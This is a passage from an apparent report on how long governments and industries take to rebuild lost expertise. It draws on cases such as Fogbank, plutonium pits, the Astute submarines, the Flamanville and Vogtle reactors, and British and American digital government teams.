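
The NNSA had estimated that relearning would take two years in the new factory, and it took about that long. If the factory had opened in March 2005 and everything else had gone the same way, usable Fogbank would have arrived in the spring of 2007, in time for the September deadline. GAO noticed that the factory's opening and the warhead were each about a year late. On this evidence, the programme missed its deadline because of poor management, though it needed the two years of relearning because knowledge had been lost.

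This calculation is rough. The second of the two years included an emergency effort by several laboratories and factories, and without it relearning might have taken three or four years. The staff had also been learning in the pilot plant since 2000, with one interruption. Still, the two-year estimate was much better than the case's reputation suggests.

The two explanations also overlap, because some of the bad management came from a lack of expertise in construction management. Nobody had listed this among the lost skills, but its absence delayed the programme by a year. The Fogbank factory was the first new manufacturing plant at Y-12 in thirty years, and GAO pointed out that people there had no recent experience of managing such a construction project or of applying the safety guidelines to one. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments.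 It also disagreed with the NNSA about what the guidelines required, until the agency told it, at a late stage, to meet stricter rules.

Other delays came from divided authority, and more expertise in making Fogbank would not have prevented them. The manager of the W76 programme depended on the factory, but a separate part of the organisation controlled its construction. When the factory did not open on schedule, he took the problem to headquarters, where nobody resolved it.

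Because nuclear testing had ended, the NNSA could not change Fogbank's recipe and check the result, as the workers who revived Polaroid film did when they could not get the old chemicals. In 2000 the Los Alamos computer models weren't good enough to show that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy strongly preferred the original because it had a record in nuclear tests. The NNSA therefore had to recover the old process, whether or not a better one existed. By 2007 the models had improved enough to make a substitute plausible, and Los Alamos expected to certify one by the end of 2009. This fits Sims's argument quite well, since computer modeling was making an old skill less necessary. In the end the agency kept using Fogbank, and described the newly made Fogbank as at least as good as the original.

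The same GAO report covers another refurbishment, of the B61 bomb, in which the overseers lacked expertise. The Air Force was supposed to review the NNSA's design and testing, but Air Force officials said its lead project officer lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so. He did not warn the Air Force of significant concerns about the tests, and it raised none until the NNSA had done most of them and was preparing for full production. The Air Force then asked for more tests, which the NNSA planned to finish only after the refurbished bombs were back in the stockpile. The NNSA could tell from failed batches that it could not make Fogbank, but an overseer who misses a problem gets no such signal, and the Air Force learned of this one too late to prevent it.

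### Plutonium pits since 1989

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The United States used to make its pits at Rocky Flats, near Denver, which produced more than a thousand a year at its peak. In June 1989 federal agents raided the plant to investigate environmental crimes, and production stopped later that year. The country has tried on and off since then to restore some version of this capability.

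From outside, that looks like a recovery time of nearly four decades. But very little of it consists of people relearning how to make pits. The main obstacle changed several times:

| Period | What happened | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1992 | Rocky Flats stopped production and never restarted it | Safety and environmental violations, then the end of the Cold War |
| 1992–1996 | No site had the job of making pits for the stockpile | Policy |
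| 1996–2003 | Los Alamos took on the job and made the first pit that it considered good enough to certify | Skill and equipment |
| 2003–2007 | Los Alamos completed the certification and made its first pits for the stockpile | Proof of quality without nuclear tests |
| 2007 to about 2012 | Los Alamos made about thirty pits, then stopped | Little demand and a small factory |
| From 2013 | The laboratory's director halted work in the plutonium building, and it took years to resume fully | Too few safety specialists |
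| 2018–2026 | The government planned two factories and began making pits for a new warhead | Buildings, money and changing plans |

The clearest evidence about lost skill comes from pit production at Los Alamos National Laboratory between 1996 and 2007. The laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* announced the production of pits for the stockpile in its first issue of 2007. That was about eleven years after the 1996 decision to make them, or seven if the 2003 pit counts as the first output. It is unclear how much of the seven years was spent relearning, because the laboratory also had to equip a building designed for research.

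Los Alamos already had people who knew how to handle plutonium, because it had made small numbers of pits itself for nuclear tests. An organisation without such people would probably have taken longer.

Los Alamos could make a pit by 2003 but could not show that it was acceptable until 2007. Proving this took more than half as long as learning to make the pit, which is relevant to oversight bodies. When Rocky Flats was making pits, the laboratories could settle doubts with a test explosion, but Los Alamos had to rely on calculations and smaller experiments.

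The halt in 2013 shows how a shortage in a supporting specialty can stop everybody else. Work with plutonium needs specialists who keep too much of it from coming together in one place, because that can start a chain reaction and release a deadly burst of radiation. The Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* describes a meeting at which experts told Neile Miller, then the acting head of the NNSA, that Los Alamos did not have enough people who knew how to prevent such accidents. She telephoned the laboratory's director, who later stopped the work. The people who made pits still knew how to make them but could not do so without colleagues in another field, which illustrates Sims's point about specialties.

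Making enough pits has been a separate problem throughout. In the 2000s the NNSA proposed a large new pit factory, which Congress declined to fund. Congress later required the agency to reach eighty pits a year. In 2018 the agency decided to make at least thirty a year at Los Alamos from 2026, and at least fifty a year from 2030 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, in a building that the government had begun for another purpose and then abandoned. It has since postponed both dates. In October 2024 it announced that Los Alamos had made the first pit for the stockpile under this plan, for a different warhead from the one the laboratory supplied pits for in 2007.

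The South Carolina factory was still "planned" in April 2026, according to news headlines collected by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, thirty years after Los Alamos got the job of making pits and nineteen years after it made its first ones for the stockpile. The target of eighty pits a year is less than a tenth of Rocky Flats' peak output, so meeting it would not strictly restore former performance. Nobody in government wants the old volume back, so the time taken to reach the planned volume is a fairer measure, but it is also hard to determine because the plan has changed several times.

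The laboratory had made about thirty pits by about 2012. That would have solved most of the problem if only skill had been missing, because the staff who made them could have trained others and increased output. Instead, the laboratory stopped making pits again, and those staff had little of this work to do for more than a decade. Policy caused this second gap, but some of the skill had presumably faded too by 2024, so a government that keeps changing its mind about whether it wants a capability can lose the same expertise twice.

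## How long did shipyards and reactor builders need after a gap in orders?

Submarines and power reactors are easier to study than warheads because their delivery dates and costs are public. Orders are also rare, so a builder may wait ten or twenty years between finishing one and starting the next, and researchers can compare the length of that gap with the delay in the next project. But a builder returning after a long gap usually has a new design, often under new safety rules and a new kind of contract, so a late delivery may have little to do with lost expertise.

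### Britain's Astute submarines

The Barrow shipyard in north-west England, which has built nearly all of Britain's nuclear submarines, laid the keel of its last Vanguard-class boat in February 1993 and the keel of the first Astute-class boat in January 2001. Employment at the yard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The gap in design work was longer, at almost twenty years, according to RAND, an American research organisation that the British defence ministry asked for lessons from the programme. The yard designed and built surface ships in the meantime, which kept some of its people employed. But these ships were much simpler than nuclear submarines, and once work on Astute began, they took designers away from the submarine programme.

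Two teams competed to design Astute and build the first three boats. One included VSEL, which then owned the Barrow shipyard, and its bid allowed for higher prices from suppliers that had not made submarine equipment for years. The ministry preferred a lower bid from GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine but bought the yard during the competition. The two teams worked separately to keep the competition fair until the ministry signed the £2.4 billion contract in March 1997. The shipyard's staff saw the details only after that, and realised that their new owner had not understood how hard the job would be.

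By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late. The yard no longer had people who knew in detail how to build a submarine efficiently, and it still used old methods. For example, it used no pipe longer than two metres, the most a worker could carry into the boat, so the pipework needed a great many welds. Its craftsmen were used to filling in sparse drawings from experience, and they struggled with new drawings that specified each step.

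Other causes had little to do with lost expertise. The ministry had assumed that only four of the thirteen major systems would be new, but ten were new or heavily modified. The contract also paid the yard according to how much pipe and cable it had installed, so the yard installed them before the design was ready and later had to rip some out.

In 2003 the ministry bought help from Electric Boat, an American builder of nuclear submarines. About a hundred of its designers and managers joined the project, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest in the United States, connected by a secure data link. They helped set up the design software, worked on the detailed drawings, and taught the yard's staff newer ways of fitting out sections of hull. An Electric Boat employee eventually became project director. Like the Glasgow physicists who learned from a Russian visitor, the yard could get help because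 people elsewhere still had the skill.

The Royal Navy commissioned Astute in August 2010. In 2009 figures quoted by RAND, the National Audit Office put the delay at 57 months and the extra cost at £1.35 billion, or 53%.

Later boats took about as long as the first, or longer. The navy commissioned the second, Ambush, in March 2013, nine years and five months after the yard laid its keel, compared with nine years and seven months for Astute. The third took eleven years. Many of the people RAND interviewed thought the yard was not applying the lessons of the first boat to later ones. But the ministry also deliberately slowed the programme to avoid another gap before the next class of submarine, so these build times probably understate how much the yard had learned.

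The ministry had also lost expertise. It had stationed about fifty people at Barrow to oversee the Vanguard boats, but kept only four there for Astute because it expected the contractor to manage the risks. It assumed the skilled staff it was shedding would move to industry, but many retired or changed careers. With so few people at the yard and no master schedule to measure progress against, the ministry had little idea how late the work was. It began rebuilding its presence in 2003 and had more than thirty people there by 2011.

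RAND criticizes the ministry for setting a budget and a schedule without allowing for the time the industry would need to relearn its work. It does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap regardless of cost.

### Flamanville 3

Before Flamanville 3, France last began building a reactor in 1991, at Civaux. EDF, the state-controlled electricity company, poured the first concrete for Flamanville 3 in December 2007, expecting to spend €3.3 billion and finish in 54 months. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, seventeen years later, and by then estimated the cost at about €13.2 billion in 2015 prices.

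EDF asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to investigate what had gone wrong. In *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville*, Folz (2019) described a loss of skill among most of those involved, because specialists had retired and others had not used what they knew. EDF was out of practice at running a big project, and its design offices sometimes issued specifications that nobody could meet. The Chalon factory, which made reactor parts, had lost much of its know-how during years of too little work.

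Welding was the worst problem. In 2010 the manufacturer found defects in 80% of one set of welds on the lid of the reactor vessel, and it took until 2015 to repair them. Workers then made faulty welds on the main steam pipes, eight of them in places very hard to reach. EDF proposed leaving those eight alone or repairing them after the reactor started, but the safety authority refused both. The Assemblée nationale's *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, the record of a parliamentary hearing, attributes such defects partly to a loss of industrial skills.

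Some inspectors had lost competence too. Folz thought they were often so overwhelmed by nuclear paperwork that they forgot the importance of closely watching manual work. In one case they passed the welds on the brackets for the reactor building's main crane, but the welds turned out to have numerous defects. Another company had to design and make new brackets, which delayed the project by more than a year.

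Even so, the 54-month plan makes the delay look worse than it was. EDF had needed 98 months from first concrete to fuel loading at Civaux 2, the last reactor before the gap, and 142 months at Chooz B1, the first of that design. Flamanville 3 took about 197 months to reach the same point. The plan implied about 47, since the steps after fuel loading usually take five to ten months. So of an overrun of roughly 150 months, somewhere between a third and two thirds came from a plan that EDF's own experience contradicted. Folz called the original estimates unrealistic "at best". (The lower share is probably nearer the truth, because EDF had spare capacity in the 1990s and was in less of a hurry.)

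Some of the other problems came from the project's design and management rather than from lost skill. The reactor was an EPR, a new design that needed 1.8 times as much concrete as its predecessor. EDF had barely begun the detailed engineering when it launched the project, and it did not appoint a full-time project director until 2015.

EDF attributed 35% of the extra cost of its contracts to larger quantities and added work, 12% to regulation, 15% to delay, and 38% to mishaps and the difficulties of a first reactor. EDF did not list lost skill separately, but it would presumably appear mostly in the last two categories, which total 53%. That total is only a rough guide, since skilled workers also have mishaps, and more experienced designers might have estimated the quantities better.

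### Vogtle's two reactors

Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, were the first reactors built from scratch in the United States in more than thirty years, according to Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024). The builders poured the first nuclear concrete in March 2013, and the owners expected both reactors to be running by 2017. Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024. The budget was about $14 billion, but *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) puts the final cost at about $31 billion for the owners, or nearly $35 billion including payments by Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, which went bankrupt in 2017. A Georgia regulator told S&P Global (2024) that the state had paid for the learning curve for all of America.

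Spangler and colleagues sort the causes into two groups. Some came from building the first AP1000 reactor in the United States, especially from starting before the design was complete. The project needed more than 180 licence amendments. Others came from building the country's first reactor in a long time, which required training a new workforce and finding or setting up factories for the parts.

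The U.S. Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* lists a shortage of experienced labour as one of seven root causes. It estimates that builders can save more by avoiding rework and delays than by making experienced workers more productive. But it explains that rework depends largely on the completeness of the design and the proficiency of the contractor, so some of that saving also requires expertise, mainly among managers and engineers.

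The second reactor went much better than the first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024) compares the number of days that each took over the final stages:

| Stage | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold pressure test to start of hot test | 191 | 103 |
| Hot test | 94 | 42 |
| End of hot test to regulator's finding that fuel could be loaded | 371 | 88 |
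| Regulator's finding to fuel loading | 71 | 20 |
| Fuel loading to first heating of the fuelled reactor | 56 | 35 |

In total, Unit 3 took 783 days and Unit 4 took 288, or 63% less. The improvement over the whole project was smaller, and the U.S. Department of Energy estimates that Unit 4 was about 20% cheaper to build. Part of the gain must have come from solving the new design's problems on Unit 3, and part from workers getting better at their jobs. Still, the comparison suggests people can improve very quickly when they do the same work twice in a row. As of September 2024, no American customer had signed a contract for another new reactor, so the country had nowhere to use much of this experience.

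### How much of the delay came from lost expertise?

China provides a useful comparison, because it built both of these designs while its nuclear industry was busy with other reactors.

| Design and interval | Builder returning after a gap | Builder that had kept working |
|---|---|---|
| EPR, first concrete to fuel loading | Flamanville 3: about 197 months | Taishan 1 and 2: 102 and 108 months |
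| AP1000, first concrete to commercial operation | Vogtle 3: about 124 months | Sanmen and Haiyang, four reactors: 103 to 113 months |

The gap seems to have mattered a lot for the EPR and rather little for the AP1000. If the Chinese times show how long a practised industry needs to build a new design, Flamanville took more than seven years longer than such an industry would have needed, and Vogtle took between one and two years longer. Most of Vogtle's seven-year delay would then have happened even without the gap.

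Other differences between the projects complicate both comparisons. Taishan started almost two years after Flamanville and could avoid some of its mistakes. It also had more space, and its managers worked on site from start to finish. Folz still gives some of the credit to China's steady building, which had maintained and enlarged its supply of qualified welders. With the AP1000, China started first and had to redesign the main coolant pumps. Vogtle had the advantage of starting later, but a bankruptcy and a pandemic disrupted its construction.

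China is now building more AP1000s, slightly modified. Spangler and colleagues found that these were reaching each construction milestone in about half the time the first four took, on average, though most are unfinished. The same industry was in practice both times, so the first four must have been slow largely because the design was new.

South Korea is the usual example of a country that avoided a gap. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that South Korea left less than two years between projects, built reactors in pairs, and repeated each design about ten times. Its large reactors cost about $2,300 per kilowatt of capacity, before interest, compared with about $11,000 at Vogtle. But repeating a design cut the cost of later reactors by only 20–30%, which can't explain a nearly fivefold difference. Part of the rest may come from having a practised workforce even for the first reactor in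 a series, but the countries also differ in wages, regulation and management.

Steady work is also not enough if the designs keep changing. American builders brought twelve reactors into service in 1974 alone, but the country's industry as a whole showed little sign of learning from experience. The Department of Energy thinks this may be partly because the industry built more than fifty different designs.

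Restarting production of an old design avoids some of this confusion. Demand for the Stinger, an American shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That April, Greg Hayes, then chief executive of its maker, Raytheon, told investors that the Pentagon had not bought a Stinger in about eighteen years, although the company was still making some for a foreign customer. Some parts were no longer sold, so Raytheon would have to redesign electronics in the missile's seeker.

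In 2023 another Raytheon executive, Wes Kremer, told the news site Defense One that the company had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new ones. He expected the first missiles about thirty months after the order, mostly because the company had to set up the factory and train its workers.

The length of the gap seems to be a poor guide to the delay. The United States finished Vogtle about seven years late after about 35 years without starting a new reactor, while France's project was more than twelve years late after a gap of about sixteen years. Two projects prove very little, but recovery time also depended only weakly on the length of the gap in the learning model.

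### What carries over to office work

Some of these delays would not affect an oversight body, because it does no construction. Repairing a faulty pipe in a reactor may hold up hundreds of people, whereas an auditor who finds a mistake in a report can usually correct it within days. A tax inspectorate also handles many small cases. Its staff could repeat a task within a month, while a shipyard might repeat one only every few years, so they should relearn it correspondingly faster. The inspectorate would also rarely have to wait for a supplier to reopen a factory.

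The overseers' trouble is more relevant. The British ministry cut its staff at Barrow before it knew whether the contractor could work unsupervised, and the French inspectors kept up with the paperwork but missed bad welds. Vogtle's biggest improvement came between the hot test and the regulator's finding, when checking and documentation matter a lot (though Unit 3 also needed repairs at that stage). This suggests that practice speeds up inspection and record-keeping as well as construction.

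Barrow's designers had stayed employed by working on surface ships, but this related and easier work did not keep them ready to design submarines. Auditors who spend six years reviewing a program's output might similarly lose the ability to do the audits themselves, even though they stay busy.

An office that had lost a skill could buy help from another office that still had it, as Britain did from Electric Boat. The United States could lend Britain a hundred submarine designers and managers because it had kept designing submarines. Borrowed auditors would have to learn local law, but they would not need a specialized facility like a shipyard. If most countries' tax inspectorates had stopped reading ledgers at about the same time, however, those countries would have no experienced auditors to lend.

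## How long have governments taken to rebuild in-house digital skills?

Digital skills should be among the quickest kinds of expertise for a government to rebuild. Nearly every large employer needs software developers, while only a few need submarine designers, so a government can hire people who already have the skills. Britain has been trying to rebuild its digital skills since 2010, and its auditors have checked on progress every few years. The United States began a similar effort in 2014, closed or converted its best-known teams in 2025, and started hiring again within a year.

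### What British officials could no longer do

From the 1990s, British departments handed much of their computing to large suppliers under long contracts. Limits on staff numbers encouraged such dependence. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), these limits made it easier to hire outside workers than permanent staff, although the average contractor in central government cost three times as much a year as the average civil servant.

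Suppose a benefits office wants to add one question to an online form. Somebody has to specify the change, including which other systems will use the answer and what happens if a claimant leaves it blank. Others have to judge the supplier's price, make the change and fix whatever it breaks. If the office has outsourced all of this, it may be quoted £200,000 and four months and not know whether a competent programmer could do the job in a week.

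The government's real position was arguably worse. Chris Chant, the civil servant who first ran the Government Digital Service (GDS), said in an October 2011 speech that it was "completely unacceptable" that officials did not know what systems they owned, what these cost, or whether anyone used them (quoted in GDS's *A GDS Story 2011*). A year earlier Francis Maude, the minister for the Cabinet Office, had complained in a Cabinet Office statement (2010) that he had inherited contracts limiting how many people could use some online services.

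Officials who managed these contracts did not learn to manage the services. A 2011 post on Puffbox, a blog about government websites, includes the remark that you don't learn if someone else is doing the work for you. The department then oversees a supplier that understands the system much better than its own officials do, as the defence ministry did at Barrow.

Some of these weaknesses have lasted. After the 2024 election, the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, studied technology suppliers and found that teams often hurried to award contracts before they fully understood what they needed. Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues* reported that the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine spending, blamed repeated delays and overruns on the government's struggle to act as an "intelligent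 customer". In June 2026 the committee complained in its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) that officials had marked several of its recommendations as closed without fully carrying them out.

### From a letter to a working website

In the summer of 2010 the government asked the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox to review Directgov, then its main website. On 14 October, in *Directgov 2010 and Beyond*, she called for "revolution not evolution" (Lane Fox, 2010). In *Francis Maude's reply to Martha Lane Fox's letter*, Maude (2010) said he was inclined to accept all her proposals but had to consult his colleagues first.

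Chant took charge of the new organisation in November. He told Tom Loosemore, who had helped with the review, to "get the people you need" for a team, according to the Government Digital Service's *A GDS Story 2010*. The first four members moved into an office near Waterloo station in January 2011. They and about a dozen others built a prototype of a single government website and opened it to the public on 11 May.

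The Government Digital Service's *Alpha.gov.uk wrap-up* (2011) reports that the site took 12 weeks to build, cost £261,000 and launched one day late. The team included people from inside and outside government, and all but a handful then became full-time civil servants at GDS.

It was only a prototype, and covered a hundred of the things that people most often needed from the government. Loosemore admitted that the team had run out of time to add menus for browsing, and that the 100,000 visits it received came disproportionately from younger people who liked new technology. Leisa Reichelt, a specialist in designing for users, criticised the team for not hiring anyone to lead that part of the work. (GDS later hired her as its head of user research.)

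GDS delivered its first finished product, a petitions website, in July 2011 after eight weeks' work. GOV.UK, the full version of the single website, replaced Directgov on 17 October 2012, almost exactly two years after Lane Fox's letter. Within three years it had also replaced 1,882 websites belonging to separate public bodies.

The time to first output was about seven months if the prototype counts, nine months if the petitions site does, and two years if only GOV.UK counts. All three are much shorter than the eight years the nuclear agency needed for Fogbank. The main reason is probably that GDS recruited people who already had the skills, whereas nobody outside the weapons complex had ever made Fogbank.

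GDS also had existing staff to build on because it absorbed Directgov. Mike Bracken, who became head of GDS in 2011, took over more than a hundred people. Sarah Richards, who had worked on Directgov and later led the writing of content for GOV.UK, thought GDS could not have published the new site so quickly without the old one. Her colleagues had already been closing hundreds of websites, often by going around the rules. The old staff knew what the public asked for and how departments behaved, which the newcomers could not have learned at a software company.

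### How GDS worked, and where it needed a minister

The Government Digital Service (GDS) kept its early team small and expert. Its *GOV.UK from alpha to beta* (2011) describes how the outside designers and developers stayed on when work on the full website began, alongside specialists who had run government sites for years. They released working versions early, watched people use them, and changed what did not work. This gave them practice, because a team that releases something every few weeks has many more chances to learn from its mistakes than one that waits five years for a supplier.

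Showing work early also had a political purpose. Loosemore told his team to make something that would make ministers say "I want one of those". Anyone can try a working page and compare it with the existing one, including ministers, few of whom can judge a specification for a website.

The rest of the method applied to departments that GDS did not run. GDS set common standards for online services, had a say over departments' technology spending, and set up purchasing schemes that made it easier for them to buy from small companies. In 2012 it chose 25 services, known as exemplars, for departments to redesign from start to finish as demonstrations of the new approach.

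A team can build a prototype with a modest budget and permission, but GDS could not close a department's website or block its next big contract unless a minister was willing to argue with that department. The spending controls and the single website therefore depended heavily on Maude. So did the standards, insofar as GDS could enforce them by refusing money to projects that ignored them.

By GDS's own estimate, the controls cut technology spending by £1.3 billion over the five years to April 2016. The estimate depends on a guess about what departments would otherwise have spent, but the GDS budget for 2011–12 was £22.3 million, so even a much smaller saving would have paid for the organisation several times over.

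By March 2015, 15 of the UK government's 25 "exemplar" digital services were live and another five were in public trials. The National Audit Office reported in 2017 that the Government Digital Service had enough data to compare costs and benefits for 22 of the 25 and found that only 12 were worth more than they cost.

Putting a good website in front of an old system may save very little. People can apply for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, through an online form, but caseworkers then have to type the information into several older systems. The Government Digital Service (GDS) had brought in excellent skills for designing the form, but replacing the older systems also required people who understood technology from the 1980s and 1990s, and the authority to reorganise the offices that used it.

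### More money and less influence

Maude left the Cabinet Office in 2015. Bracken left GDS the same year, followed by several other senior staff. The government then gave GDS £455 million for the next four years. That was about £114 million a year, roughly five times its 2011–12 budget. If money had been the main constraint, GDS should have become more effective.

In March 2017, the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) found that people across government thought the Government Digital Service (GDS) had struggled to adapt to its changing role. The NAO credited GDS with reshaping the government's approach to technology, but warned that it was trying to do too much and that it was unclear who was accountable for what. Written knowledge is easier to keep than tacit knowledge, but it still has to be maintained, and some of GDS's guidance overlapped while some had disappeared, leaving broken links.

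GDS's most ambitious system, an identity service called Verify, also disappointed. GDS announced it in August 2011 as a way for people to prove who they were to any department. Some people found it hard to use, and by 2017 GDS was letting nine of the twelve services that had adopted it offer other ways to log in. GDS later started again with One Login, which had more than 3 million accounts by October 2024. Identity took about thirteen years and two attempts, compared with eight weeks for the petitions site, because it had to work with many departments' old records and all of their users.

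Not everybody at GDS would have blamed a shortage of skill. In *Re-igniting the e-government revolution*, Davies (2018) looked back on his four years as GDS's director of strategy and was already asking whether the revolution could start again.

In 2020 an advisory council recommended dividing the work. The government did so in January 2021, creating the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) to lead on strategy, standards and skills while GDS concentrated on building products. CDDO was small and could not make departments act unless their most senior officials agreed. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) praised it for setting realistic goals, but warned that without sustained support its plan would "peter out as its predecessors have done".

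Four years later the government reunited the two organisations as the Government Digital Service, a change it announced in 2024 (POST, *Digital Transformation in Government*, 2025). Murray, the minister responsible, told Parliament that digital, data and AI teams had been working in a single centre since January 2025 (*Electronic Government*, 2026).

That arrangement lasted about eighteen months. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the merged GDS. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), GDS moved to the culture department, while the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems. The move put GDS in its third department in about two years.

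On 14 July Mian (2026), the department's most senior official, wrote to MPs about its plans for improving digital and AI skills, though some of these plans were still to come. Eight days later the government announced that it was breaking up the department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, notes that the department had brought together civil servants with real expertise, but quotes a critic who listed "perpetual restructuring" among the department's problems.

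Moving an organisation on paper can break up working relationships between teams, even though its programmers keep their skills. The transactional knowledge that Sims found at Los Alamos depends on such relationships. For example, GDS staff who knew whom to ask about AI in 2025 may have found in 2026 that this person worked for a different department.

### Skills outside the central team

A civil service of more than half a million people needs digital specialists in every large department, and senior officials who know enough to make sensible decisions about their work. Two simple measures give a rough idea of progress on the specialists.

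| Period | Digital specialists as a share of civil servants | Recruitment campaigns for digital jobs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 22% |
| 2021 | 3% | – |
| 2022–23 | 4% | 37% |
| 2024–25 | about 6% | 50% |

The NAO compared the 4% with an industry average of 8–12%, and found that digital vacancies had risen to 4,100 while the number of apprentices had fallen by a fifth in little over a year. By early 2025 the share had reached about 6%, the benchmark for other national governments. The largest departments averaged only 5%, and the benchmark for regulated private industries was still 8–12%.

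The increase is encouraging but may be slightly smaller than it looks. The 2025 review also reports that digital headcount grew by only 31% over five years, apparently across the whole public sector. Digital headcount may have grown faster in central government than elsewhere, or departments may have started counting some existing jobs as digital. The mix of jobs matters too, and the civil service had about two technical specialists for every non-technical one, such as a project manager, compared with four at successful companies.

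Hiring got harder over the same period, most obviously because the government paid technical architects, who design how systems fit together, about £30,000 a year less than private employers did. Relatively few people left each year (between 6% and 15%), but according to the 2025 review, the lack of rewards for good work may be driving out the best staff. Departments therefore kept buying skills from outside. In 2023, thirteen years after Lane Fox's letter, the public sector spent about £26 billion on digital technology and data. Of this, £14.5 billion went to contractors, consultants and companies that run services, nearly three times the £5 billion or so spent on permanent staff.

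Progress among senior officials has been slower. CDDO had wanted 6,500 of them to take digital training, but only about 200 had done so by early 2023. In the government's survey for the 2025 review, just four central departments had digital leaders on their executive committees, and only 28% of respondents thought their organisation could manage its suppliers' performance properly. The people who approve a contract may therefore still be unable to judge a bid, even if experts on their staff could.

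The results are very uneven. GOV.UK remains a model for other countries, and the Home Office worked with two other departments to automate residence checks for more than 6 million people who applied to stay in Britain after it left the European Union. At least 15% of staff at the Met Office, the national weather service, are digital specialists. But 47% of central government services had no digital route, and 28% of central departments' systems were outdated in 2024, up from 26% the year before.

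(The department that published the review was also setting up a new digital centre, and had some interest in finding that earlier arrangements had failed. But the NAO had no such interest, and in 2023 it had already concluded that a decade of attempts had brought "little lasting success".)

More recent findings are similar. The Institute for Government, a think tank, judged in 2026 that the government's latest plan contained some good initiatives but fell far short of setting out how to transform the state. In June, *Rewiring the state* (2026), an inquiry by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, found no detailed, measurable plan and critical gaps in the digital workforce. The National Audit Office said in July that the government still needed a clearer picture of which digital skills it lacked. Without one, it is hard to estimate how long rebuilding them will take.

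In its reply to the MPs, the government did not respond to a proposal to appoint a single chief digital officer at the highest rank of the civil service, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). But it promised a strategy for depending less on particular suppliers and, by the end of 2026, a plan for a team to replace old systems.

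The shortage also affects people who check others' work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Watchdog Urges Government to Embed Risk Management into Decision Making* (2026) describes an NAO report from November on risk management across government. Among other problems, the auditors found that members of the committees that advise public bodies on audit and risk had gaps in their knowledge of subjects such as cybersecurity, which limited the committees' work. Such a committee can approve a weak security plan without noticing its flaws, much as the Air Force failed to question the tests on its refurbished bomb.

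### The American teams

The American government set up two expert teams, the US Digital Service and 18F, in 2014, after its health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, failed at launch in October 2013. The US Digital Service worked from the president's executive office, while 18F belonged to the General Services Administration, which handles buildings and purchasing for the rest of the government. Other agencies paid for 18F's help. Like GDS, both teams recruited people from technology companies to work on public services.

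The US Digital Service and 18F lasted about eleven years. In January 2025 the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for its campaign to cut the government, and in March it closed 18F. By spring 2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 IT workers, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*.

In December 2025 the administration announced a replacement of sorts, the US Tech Force, which initially aimed to recruit about 1,000 people. Most recruits are early in their careers and serve for two years, after which they can try to stay or leave for a company. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, vets applicants and gives other agencies a shared list to choose from, so they don't each have to run their own competition.

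In April 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had a list of just over 700 Tech Force candidates for agencies, but its director was not sure that anybody had started work (FedScoop, *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*). In May agencies had hired about 200 people, and about 10 of them had started. By November about 500 had started, according to Robles (2026) in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. That was half the goal (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026), though it was within the range of 300 to 500 that the programme's director had hoped to reach by the end of the summer.

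The government took about eleven months from the announcement, and twenty from the closure of 18F, to get 500 engineers working. A shared list evidently helps, because an agency can choose somebody within weeks. But the agency still has to make an offer and check the person's background, and these steps seem to have caused most of the delay in the spring.

The number of engineers is also a poor measure of what they can do. GDS put its first recruits in one office, where they worked on one website and learned from each other. The Tech Force spreads its members across many agencies, and some will presumably spend their first months learning how a forty-year-old payment system works, with few colleagues left to explain it. Five hundred people is only about 3% of the number who left IT jobs, although many of those jobs were probably of a different kind.

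Members who started in May 2026 can leave when their two-year terms end in May 2028, just when they have become most useful. Much of their experience will probably go with them, as it did at the Mississippi ambulance companies. Unless many members stay on, the government will have to keep recruiting just to maintain the same level of expertise.

The Tech Force also plans to borrow managers from companies. These managers take unpaid leave and can keep company shares that they have earned but not yet received. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* lists Google's public sector business and Palantir among the partners. Borrowing brings in experienced managers quickly. But governments want in-house skill partly to judge what suppliers offer, and a manager who expects to return to a supplier is not in the best position to do that.

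### A first team and a whole government

A government seems to need between seven months and two years to build a first good team, if it can hire from a healthy private market and has a minister prepared to back the work. The best evidence is Britain's figures, which come from one unusually successful case. The Tech Force had people at work within about six months of its announcement, but it is too early to know how good their work will be.

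Competence across government takes far longer. More than sixteen years after Lane Fox's letter, Britain has a respected central team and some strong departments, but many others still depend on suppliers. Counting from the letter may understate the time needed, because GDS was far from the first attempt. The NAO counted eleven government strategies for digital improvement over the 25 years to 2021.

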